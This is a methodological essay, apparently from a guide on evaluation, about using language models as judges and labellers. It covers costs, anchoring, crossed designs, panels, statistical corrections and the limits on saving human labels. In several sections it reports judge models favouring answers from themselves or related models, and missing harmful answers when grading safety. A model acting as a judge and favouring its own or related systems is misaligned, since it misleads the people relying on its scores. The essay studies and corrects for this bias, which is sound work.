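Independent labels need not cost much. At the 2023 crowd-work price of about nine cents a label, three labels for each of 1,000 test messages would cost $270. A thousand messages are enough to measure an accuracy near 90% to within about two points either way. Labelling all 10,000 would cost $2,700 and narrow the margin to about 0.6 points. Trained labellers cost more, but even then a small test set with independent labels is the better buy, because 10,000 labels from the frontier model would only give a very precise measure of agreement with that model.

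The team should draw the 1,000 messages at random from the traffic it wants to filter. If it takes only messages the frontier model was sure about, having humans label them won't remove the selection bias.

### Anchoring

People who see the model's answer first drift towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Showing it first is still tempting, because correcting a draft seems quicker than starting from nothing.

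In Zheng and colleagues' study of GPT-4 as a judge, people who had disagreed with GPT-4 were willing to change their choice to match it in 34% of cases. If they had made all those changes, agreement excluding ties would have risen from 85% to about 90% without any improvement in GPT-4. Some of the changes would probably have been corrections, since people miss things. Distinguishing corrections from deference would require also showing people some deliberately wrong verdicts.

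Schroeder and colleagues provide better evidence, because they compared crd-workers who saw a model's suggestions with others who did not. Without suggestions, the majority of workers chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked for an excerpt. With suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the page displayed them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the increase.

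Anchoring also spoils agreement between people as the usual check on label quality. All five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's themes when they worked unaided, but 38% when the themes were already highlighted. A paper reporting only the second figure would appear to have more reliable labels. The workers also said they understood the task better with the highlights. These were subjective themes on which unaided crd-workers often disagreed, so experts answering clearer questions would probably be swayed less.

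The simplest protection is to collect each person's label before showing them any model output, and to keep that first label as the answer key. If people later review disagreements, the team can store the revised labels separately and report scores against both sets. A team that can only afford to have people correct the model's draft labels can still have them label a random tenth of the items without seeing the drafts. The difference between the two sets of labels shows roughly how much the drafts influenced people.

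### A judge with no other job

If a team can't afford to pay people to compare all the free-text answers, it can use a judge model that neither produced the training data nor competes in the test. This removes self-preference, and it also removes most preference leakage unless the judge is related to the annotator in an undisclosed way.

The independent judge is often worth using even if it is weaker than the frontier model. A weaker judge's random errors favour neither side, and using more prompts can make up for the lost precision, but it can't correct a judge's bias toward its own answers.

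Choosing a judge from another company does much less to reduce shared mistakes, which Kim and colleagues also found between models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven companies on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 across companies. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

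A reference answer can help because the judge no longer has to rely on what it would have answered itself. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference answer. The gain depends on the reference being right, so it's best if a person writes or checks it.

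### A crossed design

If a team suspects that a judge favours students trained on its own answers, it can run the study with two annotators, as Li and colleagues did to measure preference leakage. Annotators A and B answer the same training prompts. The team trains one student on each set of answers, starting from the same base model, and both annotators then score both students. The scores below, out of 100, are invented.

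| | Judge A | Judge B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Student of A** | 74 | 66 | 70 |
| **Student of B** | 64 | 68 | 66 |
| **Lead of A's student** | +10 | −2 | +4 |

A team that used only A would report a clear win for A's student, while one that used only B would report a narrow loss. The bias shows in the difference between the two leads, which statisticians call an interaction:

interaction = (74 − 64) − (66 − 68) = 12

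An interaction of zero would mean that the gap between the students' scores is the same under both judges. A strict judge doesn't create an interaction, because it lowers both students' scores equally. A real difference in quality doesn't create one either, if both judges measure it on the same scale.

Like Li and colleagues' leakage score, the 12 points combine both judges' biases without showing how much comes from each. If both judges are equally biased, A's student is really four points better. If only A is biased, B's student is two points better, and if only B is biased, A's student is ten points better. Finding out which is true requires human verdicts on some of the answers, or at least a third judge unrelated to either annotator.

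It also misses any bias the judges share. If both score long answers higher and A's student writes longer ones, both will overrate that student, and their average score for it will be too high.

An interaction combines four scores, so it's noisier than a difference between two. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and the team uses 500 prompts, each average in the table has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The interaction's standard error is about 2.2 points, assuming the four averages are independent. A 12-point interaction would be clear, but a three-point one could easily be due to chance. The students may also differ because of chance in training, so the team should train each of them several times.

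The same arrangement works for answer keys. The team with the chat messages could have two models label the messages, train one classifier on each set of labels, and score both classifiers against both sets. If each classifier does relatively better against labels from the model it was trained on, some of its score comes from copying that model's labeling habits.

### Checking a labeller that has two jobs

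A team that still uses one model for both jobs, usually because it is cheap and seems accurate, has to check the model's judgments against people's. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to clean their safety-training data and to score the trained models, and they checked it more carefully than most teams do.

The researchers drew 200 answers, 100 that GPT-4o-mini had labelled safe and 100 that it had labelled unsafe. The sample covered three base models, three benchmarks and three levels of training: none, standard direct preference optimisation, and their method, Staged-Competence, which orders the training examples from easy to hard. Two of the researchers labelled the answers without seeing which model had written them, how it had been trained or how GPT-4o-mini had labelled them. GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels on 186 of the 200 answers, or 93%. In 13 of the 14 errors, it had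 labelled a harmful answer safe.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the harm rate was 23.5% after standard training and 9.9% after Staged-Competence. Kumar and colleagues argue that both rates are slight underestimates. They add that because standard training produces more harmful answers, the judge misses more of them, so the real advantage of Staged-Competence is, if anything, larger than reported.

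This follows if GPT-4o-mini misses the same share of each method's harmful answers. The table compares that assumption with three others and leaves out the single false alarm.

| Assumption | Standard training | Staged-Competence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini makes no errors | 23.5% | 9.9% | 13.6 |
| It misses 13 in 112 of each method's harmful answers | 26.6% | 11.2% | 15.4 |
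| 13 in 100 of its "safe" verdicts are wrong for each method | 33.4% | 21.6% | 11.8 |
| 5 in 100 "safe" verdicts are wrong for standard training, 21 in 100 for Staged-Competence | 27.3% | 28.8% | −1.5 |

In the third row, the harm rate of Staged-Competence more than doubles. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the checked sample includes untrained models. Most of their answers are harmful, so a "safe" verdict on one of those answers is more likely to be wrong. Still, the absolute harm rates could be well above the reported ones even if the ranking is right.

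The fourth row is invented to show what it would take to reverse the ranking. The results don't suggest it, but it can't be ruled out because the paper doesn't say how the 13 errors divide among the training methods. The division is worth checking because GPT-4o-mini chose the training pairs, so the models learned from answers it labeled safe, including some that were harmful. A method that learns these answers more thoroughly might produce more of the harmful answers that GPT-4o-mini misses.

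Overall agreement can't reveal such a problem. If two systems each give 200 harmful answers in 1,000, a judge that misses 50 of them from each system agrees with people 95% of the time and correctly reports a tie, at 15% each. A judge that misses none from the first system and 60 from the second agrees with people more often, 97% of the time, but wrongly reports a difference, with harm rates of 20% and 14%.

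A useful check therefore samples "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately for each system and reports the errors of each kind. It also needs more than 200 labels. With 13 errors in 100 "safe" verdicts, the true error rate could be from about 8% to 21%. A team would need to check roughly 175 "safe" verdicts per system to estimate that rate to within five percentage points.

Rescoring every answer with Claude Haiku 4.5, which had played no part in cleaning the data, would have been an easy way to separate the jobs. In the same check, it agreed with the human labels on 91% of the answers, only four fewer than GPT-4o-mini. The rescoring would have shown whether the results depended on how GPT-4o-mini classifies safety.

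Two further problems can make a labeller look better than it is. One is chance agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, evaluated 21 judges from nine providers and found that raw agreement, the usual measure, overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad. The other is a weak human comparison. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes leaving out one human annotator at a time and testing whether the model or that person agrees better with the rest. The paper warns that a model can pass this test just because the people disagree with one another, so researchers should always report human agreement too.

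*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises guidance on auditing judges that Google published in October 2026. Google recommends running the judge repeatedly on the same output to see whether its scores are stable, comparing it with experts using a measure that corrects for chance, and using more than one judge. Repeated runs can expose vague scoring instructions, but a judge that makes the same mistake every time will pass this check. Google also warns that judges may overrate related models. To detect that, a team would have to compare the judge with experts separately for each system.

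### What a panel of judges adds

Google recommends running at least two models on the same output and comparing their scores. The value of extra judges depends on how often they err together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures this with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is 0, nine judges count as nine votes. In the paper's main test φ was 0.39, so three judges would count as 1.7 votes, five as 2.0 and nine as 2.2. No number of such judges would count as more than about 2.6 votes. By the same measure, ten human labels counted as four to six votes, depending on the dataset.

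Unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, whose main tests date from September 2026, compared three language models with two decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text. Where one decision model, Jev, was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

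The researchers also tried passing a decision model's least confident verdicts to a language model. Even when they used the human labels to choose the cutoff, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. It still saves money, since the language models cost at least 16 times as much.

A panel is still the safer choice for a team that doesn't know which judge is best. In the main test of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, the panel 72.0% and the best judge 71.8%. The best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points on the three other datasets, but finding the best judge takes human labels.

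A panel also dilutes favouritism. If one of three judges gives its own student 12 extra points, the average rises by only four. Removing that judge is better, but the team should remove it for every system. Otherwise different panels score different systems, and a system can score higher just because its panel lacks a strict judge.

Disagreement within a panel also shows where human labels are most needed. The panel's majority label was right on 90.9% of the unanimous items but only 63.1% of the rest. The team should still have people check some of the unanimous items, because disagreement can't reveal mistakes that the whole panel shares.

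In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, which should stop several near-copies of one model from outvoting the others. Reweighting can't add information that none of the judges has, and its gains in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were small or unstable. One correlation-based method closed 21% of the gap to independent voting on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

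A few human labels can reduce error more than extra judges can. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* used five human-labelled datasets to correct for judges' biases, which cut the largest error in its estimates of model quality to 1.2%, about half the error of its best panel of 14 models.

### When a company's model grades its own products

AI companies also use their own models to grade their products alongside their rivals'. OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as its standard grader. Physicians wrote the criteria, which limits how much the grader's own standards can affect the scores. But GPT-4.1 still decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and when Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference on HealthBench, GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, favoured its own answers.

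In a sample of HealthBench verdicts from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched the majority of human raters 70.4% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 79.6%. OpenAI made HealthBench, so a company's own model is not always the best grader for its benchmark. Both are cheaper models, and neither figure shows favouritism. The paper also notes that HealthBench's makers refined the criteria for their grader, so a different grader might give different scores partly because the criteria suit it less well.

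In November 2025, Anthropic published an evaluation of political even-handedness in Claude and competing models. A Claude model graded the responses, and Anthropic then repeated the grading with OpenAI's GPT-5. This is a crossed design in which the graders are also among the models being graded. If Claude's lead over GPT-5 is the same under both graders, self-preference is unlikely to explain it. If the lead is larger when Claude grades, the difference between the two leads measures the graders' combined bias toward their own companies' models.

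Those leads are more informative than the overall correlation between the graders. Two graders can rank a wide range of models almost identically while each adds a few points to its own score, because the large gaps between strong and weak models dominate the correlation. Regrading also can't detect a view that both graders share. Political balance has no answer key, and two models with similar training may agree on what a balanced answer looks like when many voters would not. Testing for a shared view requires human raters with different politics.

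### What a paper should disclose

Readers can work out most of the likely biases themselves if a paper gives the following details:

- which model did each job, with its exact version and the dates of the runs, including any model that filtered data or chose test items
- any known relation between the annotator, the judge and the systems compared, such as a shared developer, base model or source of training data
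- who labelled the test, what instructions they had, how well they agreed, and whether they saw any model output before deciding
- how many items the team dropped, and on whose verdict
- for each system compared, how many errors of each kind the judge or labeller made on a human-labelled sample, and how the team drew that sample
- the main results under at least one other judge, whether or not the ranking changes

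For the team with the chat messages, this would take about a paragraph and a small table. The team should also release the test items with every system's answer, every model verdict and every human label, if privacy allows. Other researchers could then rescore the comparison with a judge they choose, including one developed after the study.

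## Correcting scores with a small human-labelled sample

A team that collects a few hundred human labels to check a judge model can also use them to correct the judge's scores. Suppose a frontier model grades 10,000 answers from a small chat model as pass or fail, and people label 200 more without seeing the judge's verdicts on them. The score from the 10,000 verdicts is precise but may be biased. Comparing the human labels with the judge's verdicts on the same 200 answers gives a rough estimate of the bias, which the team can subtract from the score.

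### Correcting for the judge's error rates

A judge's sensitivity, q1, is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, q0, is the share of bad answers it fails. If the true share of good answers is θ, the judge passes q1 of the good answers and wrongly passes 1 − q0 of the bad ones. Its raw pass rate is therefore

p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives the corrected score:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1)

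If the judge passes 62% of all answers (p = 0.62), passes 90% of good ones (q1 = 0.9) and fails 80% of bad ones (q0 = 0.8), the corrected score is 0.42/0.70, or 0.60. This matches the observed pass rate: if 600 of 1,000 answers are good, the judge passes 540 of them and 80 of the 400 bad ones, for a total of 620.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and point out that an imperfect judge overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones. The judge in the example would give 20% to a system whose answers were all bad and 90% to one whose answers were all good, so a true gap of ten points between two systems would look like seven.

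### Why each system needs its own error rates

If the judge fails only 60% of its own student's bad answers, q0 for the student is 0.6, and the same raw score of 0.62 corresponds to a true score of 0.22/0.50, or 0.44. A rival with the same raw score and the original error rates has a true score of 0.60. If the team pooled its human labels and used the average q0 of 0.7 for both systems, it would report a score of 0.53 for each.

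Using an annotator's labels as the answer key produces the same problem. In the earlier example, the student scored 91% and the more accurate rival scored 83.6%, because the key marked only 47% of the student's mistakes as wrong but 90% of the rival's. Correcting each score with the key's error rates on that system's answers recovers the true accuracies of 85% for the student and 92% for the rival.

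*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports large differences of this kind in real judgments. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged two small models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality with Youden's J (q1 + q0 − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's, which was not clearly different from zero.

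The correction divides by J, so when J is 0.09, it can magnify a mismatch between the shared error rates and a system's own about elevenfold. In one of the biology comparisons, sharing error rates gave the weaker model a statistically confident lead. In Fiedler's simulations, sharing them could also be worse than no correction, for example when J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other.

### Prediction-powered inference

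Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It doesn't use the judge's error rates:

corrected score = judge's average on all items + (human average on the sample − judge's average on the sample)

Suppose the judge passes 70% of all answers. On the labelled sample, it passes 72% and people pass 64%. The judge's pass rate there is eight points too high, so the corrected score is 70% − 8 points = 62%. The human labels alone would have given 64%, but the judge passed more of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly better answers.

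This method also works for ratings on a scale. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search engines, where people label individual documents but researchers calculate the score for each query.

A tuned version controls how much the judge's verdicts count:

corrected score = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the sample)

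Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The team estimates the λ that gives the smallest uncertainty. This λ is lower when the judge is less informative. With λ = 0.7, the estimate in the example is 0.626.

### What the two methods assume

The error-rate correction assumes that q1 and q0 are the same in the labelled sample as in the full set, and prediction-powered inference assumes this of the average gap between human and judge scores. Drawing the sample at random from the system's own answers satisfies both.

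Prediction-powered inference and the error-rate correction give different results when the labelled sample has a different share of good answers from the data being scored. Suppose the team deliberately labels 100 good and 100 bad answers in the first example. The judge passes 55% of this sample and people pass 50%, so prediction-powered inference subtracts five points from 0.62 and gets 0.57. The error-rate correction still gives 0.60. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation, and they prefer the error-rate correction because teams often label a sample once and reuse it on new data. But that correction fails if the judge's error rates change, for example because the new answers are longer and the judge passes long answers more readily.

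A sample drawn by verdict, such as Kumar and colleagues' 100 "safe" and 100 "unsafe" answers, needs a different calculation. In the first example, 87.1% of the answers the judge passes are good, as are 15.8% of those it fails. To estimate the overall share of good answers, the team weights these percentages by how often the judge gives each verdict on the full set, which gives 0.62 × 0.871 + 0.38 × 0.158 = 0.60. Calculating q1 and q0 directly from such a sample would give the wrong rates, because one verdict is more common in the sample than in the full set.

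### Calculating the uncertainty

A corrected score is uncertain because both the judged set and the human-labelled sample are finite. For the error-rate correction, Lee and colleagues give the variance as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q1 + q0 − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers only the judge has scored, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of good and bad answers in the human-labelled sample. Having the judge score more answers shrinks only the first term. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side of the estimate, though Lee and colleagues add slight adjustments for small samples.

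The table applies the published variance formulas to the first example, with 10,000 judge verdicts and 200 human labels drawn at random. The last column shows how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

| Method | Centre | 95% margin | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 62% | ±1.0 points | None, because it is biased |
| Human labels alone | 60% | ±6.8 points | 200 |
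| Error-rate correction | 60% | ±6.9 points | 192 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | ±5.3 points | 333 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 60% | ±4.9 points | 392 |

The uncorrected judge gives by far the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true score. The error-rate correction removes the bias, but the resulting estimate is no better than the average of the 200 human labels alone.

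*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction in large samples. It also shows that for pass/fail verdicts the tuned version matches the most efficient estimator possible. A team that can draw a fresh random sample for each system should therefore normally use the tuned version. The error-rate correction is mainly useful when the sample has a different mix of good and bad answers from the test.

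Comparing two systems takes more labels than scoring one. If two scores each have a margin of error of 4.9 points and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a margin of about 6.9. Labelling both systems' answers to the same prompts usually narrows that margin, since a hard prompt tends to lower both scores. Fiedler calculates such intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the items at random many times, repeating the whole correction each time and reporting the range of the results. For a comparison, each redraw keeps the two systems' answers to a prompt together.

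### When a corrected judge beats human labels alone

Lee and colleagues worked out how good a judge must be for the error-rate correction to be more accurate than a direct estimate from the same number of human labels. With unlimited judge verdicts and equal q1 and q0, both must exceed about 0.854. Even then, the correction helps only if a system's true score is not too close to 0% or 100%. When q1 and q0 are 0.9, the true score must be between about 17% and 83%.

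They then measured seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons, treating the human votes as correct. None met the threshold, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, even a judge as small as GPT-4.1-mini met it, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge. The threshold applies only to the error-rate correction. Prediction-powered inference with the best λ never has a larger variance than human labels alone.

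Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on real votes from Chatbot Arena. They estimated the win rates of six models with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, using 10% of the human-labelled pairs for the correction and the rest for testing, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models with similar win rates.

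### Certifying a failure rate

Sometimes a team only needs to know whether a model fails less often than some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The test converts the limit into the rate at which the judge should flag failures, then lowers that rate to allow for uncertainty.

Suppose the limit is 25% and the judge has the error rates from the first example, so it flags 80% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. It would flag 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 27.5% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit. With 10,000 verdicts, a team that knew the error rates exactly could certify any model whose flag rate was below about 26.8%, with a 5% risk of passing a model at the limit. If the team had to estimate the error rates from 100 human-labelled answers, 25 of them bad, the cutoff would drop to about 22%, and some models that are safe enough would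 then fail.

Feng and colleagues call the resulting loss of power the "oracle gap". They measured it in simulations with the same limit and sample sizes, and on two datasets of toxic or hateful comments and one of chat answers labelled for safety. Their test kept the risk of wrongly certifying a model near 5%. It certified more of the acceptable models than a test on the human labels alone, but only when the judge was good enough. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better still, and no practical method matched a test given the judge's exact error rates.

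The guarantee relies on approximations that Feng and colleagues warn may be poor when failures are rare. This seriously limits its use in safety tests. If a model fails 1% of the time, 100 randomly chosen answers contain about one failure, which is far too few to estimate how many failures the judge misses.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, tried to narrow the gap by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range estimated from the human labels. Their method then finds the failure rate, and the judge error rates within that range, that make all the observed labels most likely. The restriction rules out extreme values that a small sample could produce by chance.

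The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% on toxic comments and chat safety, compared with the best standard methods. A version that grouped items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 23% on the comments and 30% on chat safety. Mean squared error is normally inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more human labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. However, the method introduces a small bias, and Shen and colleagues show that if the permitted rates are fixed at wrong values, the bias remains however much data the team collects.

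### A judge can at most double the value of the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many human labels a judge can save. It applies when the judge's verdicts on a model's answers are right no more often than the answers themselves, though at least half the time. No unbiased method can then do better than doubling the number of human labels, however many verdicts the judge gives. (An unbiased method is one that gives the right score on average over repeated samples.)

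In their proof, Dorner and colleagues first show that the possible saving depends only on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They use the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that each human label can be worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. Tuned prediction-powered inference approaches this value as the number of judge verdicts grows. Dorner and colleagues then show that ρ² is at most one half for every combination of error rates that meets the condition, which gives the factor of two.

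An example shows why the correlation is so low. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also right on 900. The most useful judge with that accuracy fails all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones, so only half of its fails are right. Here ρ² is 0.44, so adding the judge's verdicts to 500 human labels gives at most the precision of 900 human labels alone. A judge that passed every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but its verdicts would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

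In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the saving in human labels stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far below two. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of a pass or fail helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two when the evaluated model was about as strong as the judge or stronger. Dorner and colleagues report that in earlier studies, these corrections rarely gave the equivalent of more than 50% extra labels.

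### What the limit means for new frontier models

The limit matters most when a new model is better than every available judge. To measure an accuracy of 90% to within two percentage points, a team needs about 860 human labels, or at least 480 if it also uses a judge that is right 90% of the time. The judge adds the equivalent of at most 12.5% more human labels when the team uses the judge's binary labels as the answer key and the new model gets every question right that the judge does, plus some others.

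The annotator's own labels don't help measure its accuracy. Scored against them, it gets 100% on both the full dataset and the human-labelled sample, so prediction-powered inference just returns its accuracy against the human labels on that sample. The error-rate correction gives no estimate, because q1 is 1 and q0 is 0, which makes the formula divide by zero. A team that uses the annotator as a baseline therefore has to score it with human labels alone, even if the annotator's labels help to measure its student.

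Larger savings are possible when the judge is much better than the system it scores, which may be the case when a frontier model judges a small student. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the maximum saving rises to a factor of four. The actual saving can be smaller. In the table above, the judge was wrong on 14% of answers and the model on 40%, but each human label was still worth only about two. Savings can also be larger when checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

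In a revised version of their paper, Dorner and colleagues specify that the limit covers human labels drawn at random, not ones a team chooses as it goes along. Dividing the test by subject and correcting each part separately could therefore help, but it seldom helped much in their experiments. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in only 6 of MMLU's 57 subjects. The limit also doesn't formally cover Shen and colleagues' method, because that method is biased.

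### When the human labels are wrong or disputed

All these corrections move the judge's score towards the score people would have given, including any mistakes they would have made. Suppose people mislabel 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, independently of the judge. In the first example, they would pass 58% of the answers instead of the true 60%. Both methods would then give 58%, and more labels would only narrow the interval around that figure. The judge would also look worse than it is, with apparent rates of 0.85 and 0.70 instead of 0.9 and 0.8.

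Random mistakes by people, like independent errors in an annotator's key, usually don't change how the systems rank. Dorner and colleagues simulated an answer key with random errors that was right only 60% of the time, and it ranked ten leading models on MMLU almost perfectly. Llama 3 70B's answers were right 79% of the time, but using them as the key scrambled the ranking because the mistakes weren't random.

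Human mistakes that match the judge's are more damaging. If labellers see the judge's verdicts and copy half its mistakes, they pass 53% of the answers from the student whose raw score was 62% and whose true score was 44%. The corrected score is then also 53%. The correction has removed only half the favouritism, and the confidence interval does not account for the rest.

Labels from poorly instructed crowd-workers may themselves need correcting. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit applies to any cheap, imperfect labeller, human or not. If the crowd-workers' majority vote is less accurate than the model they are checking, even unlimited crowd labels can at most double the value of the expert labels. As models improve, the limit will apply to more tasks and to better-trained labellers.

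On some questions people disagree because there is no single right answer. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that the team has a fixed rule for settling disagreements, and suggest that for subjective tasks the target may have to be the spread of human opinion. The team has to decide what it is estimating before it collects labels. If three of five people would call a message harmful, its label is 1 under a majority rule but 0.6 if the team averages their opinions. Prediction-powered inference can use either number, but the basic error-rate correction needs a yes-or-no label. The choice can change which system scores higher, since one may do better on clear cases and another on messages that divide people.
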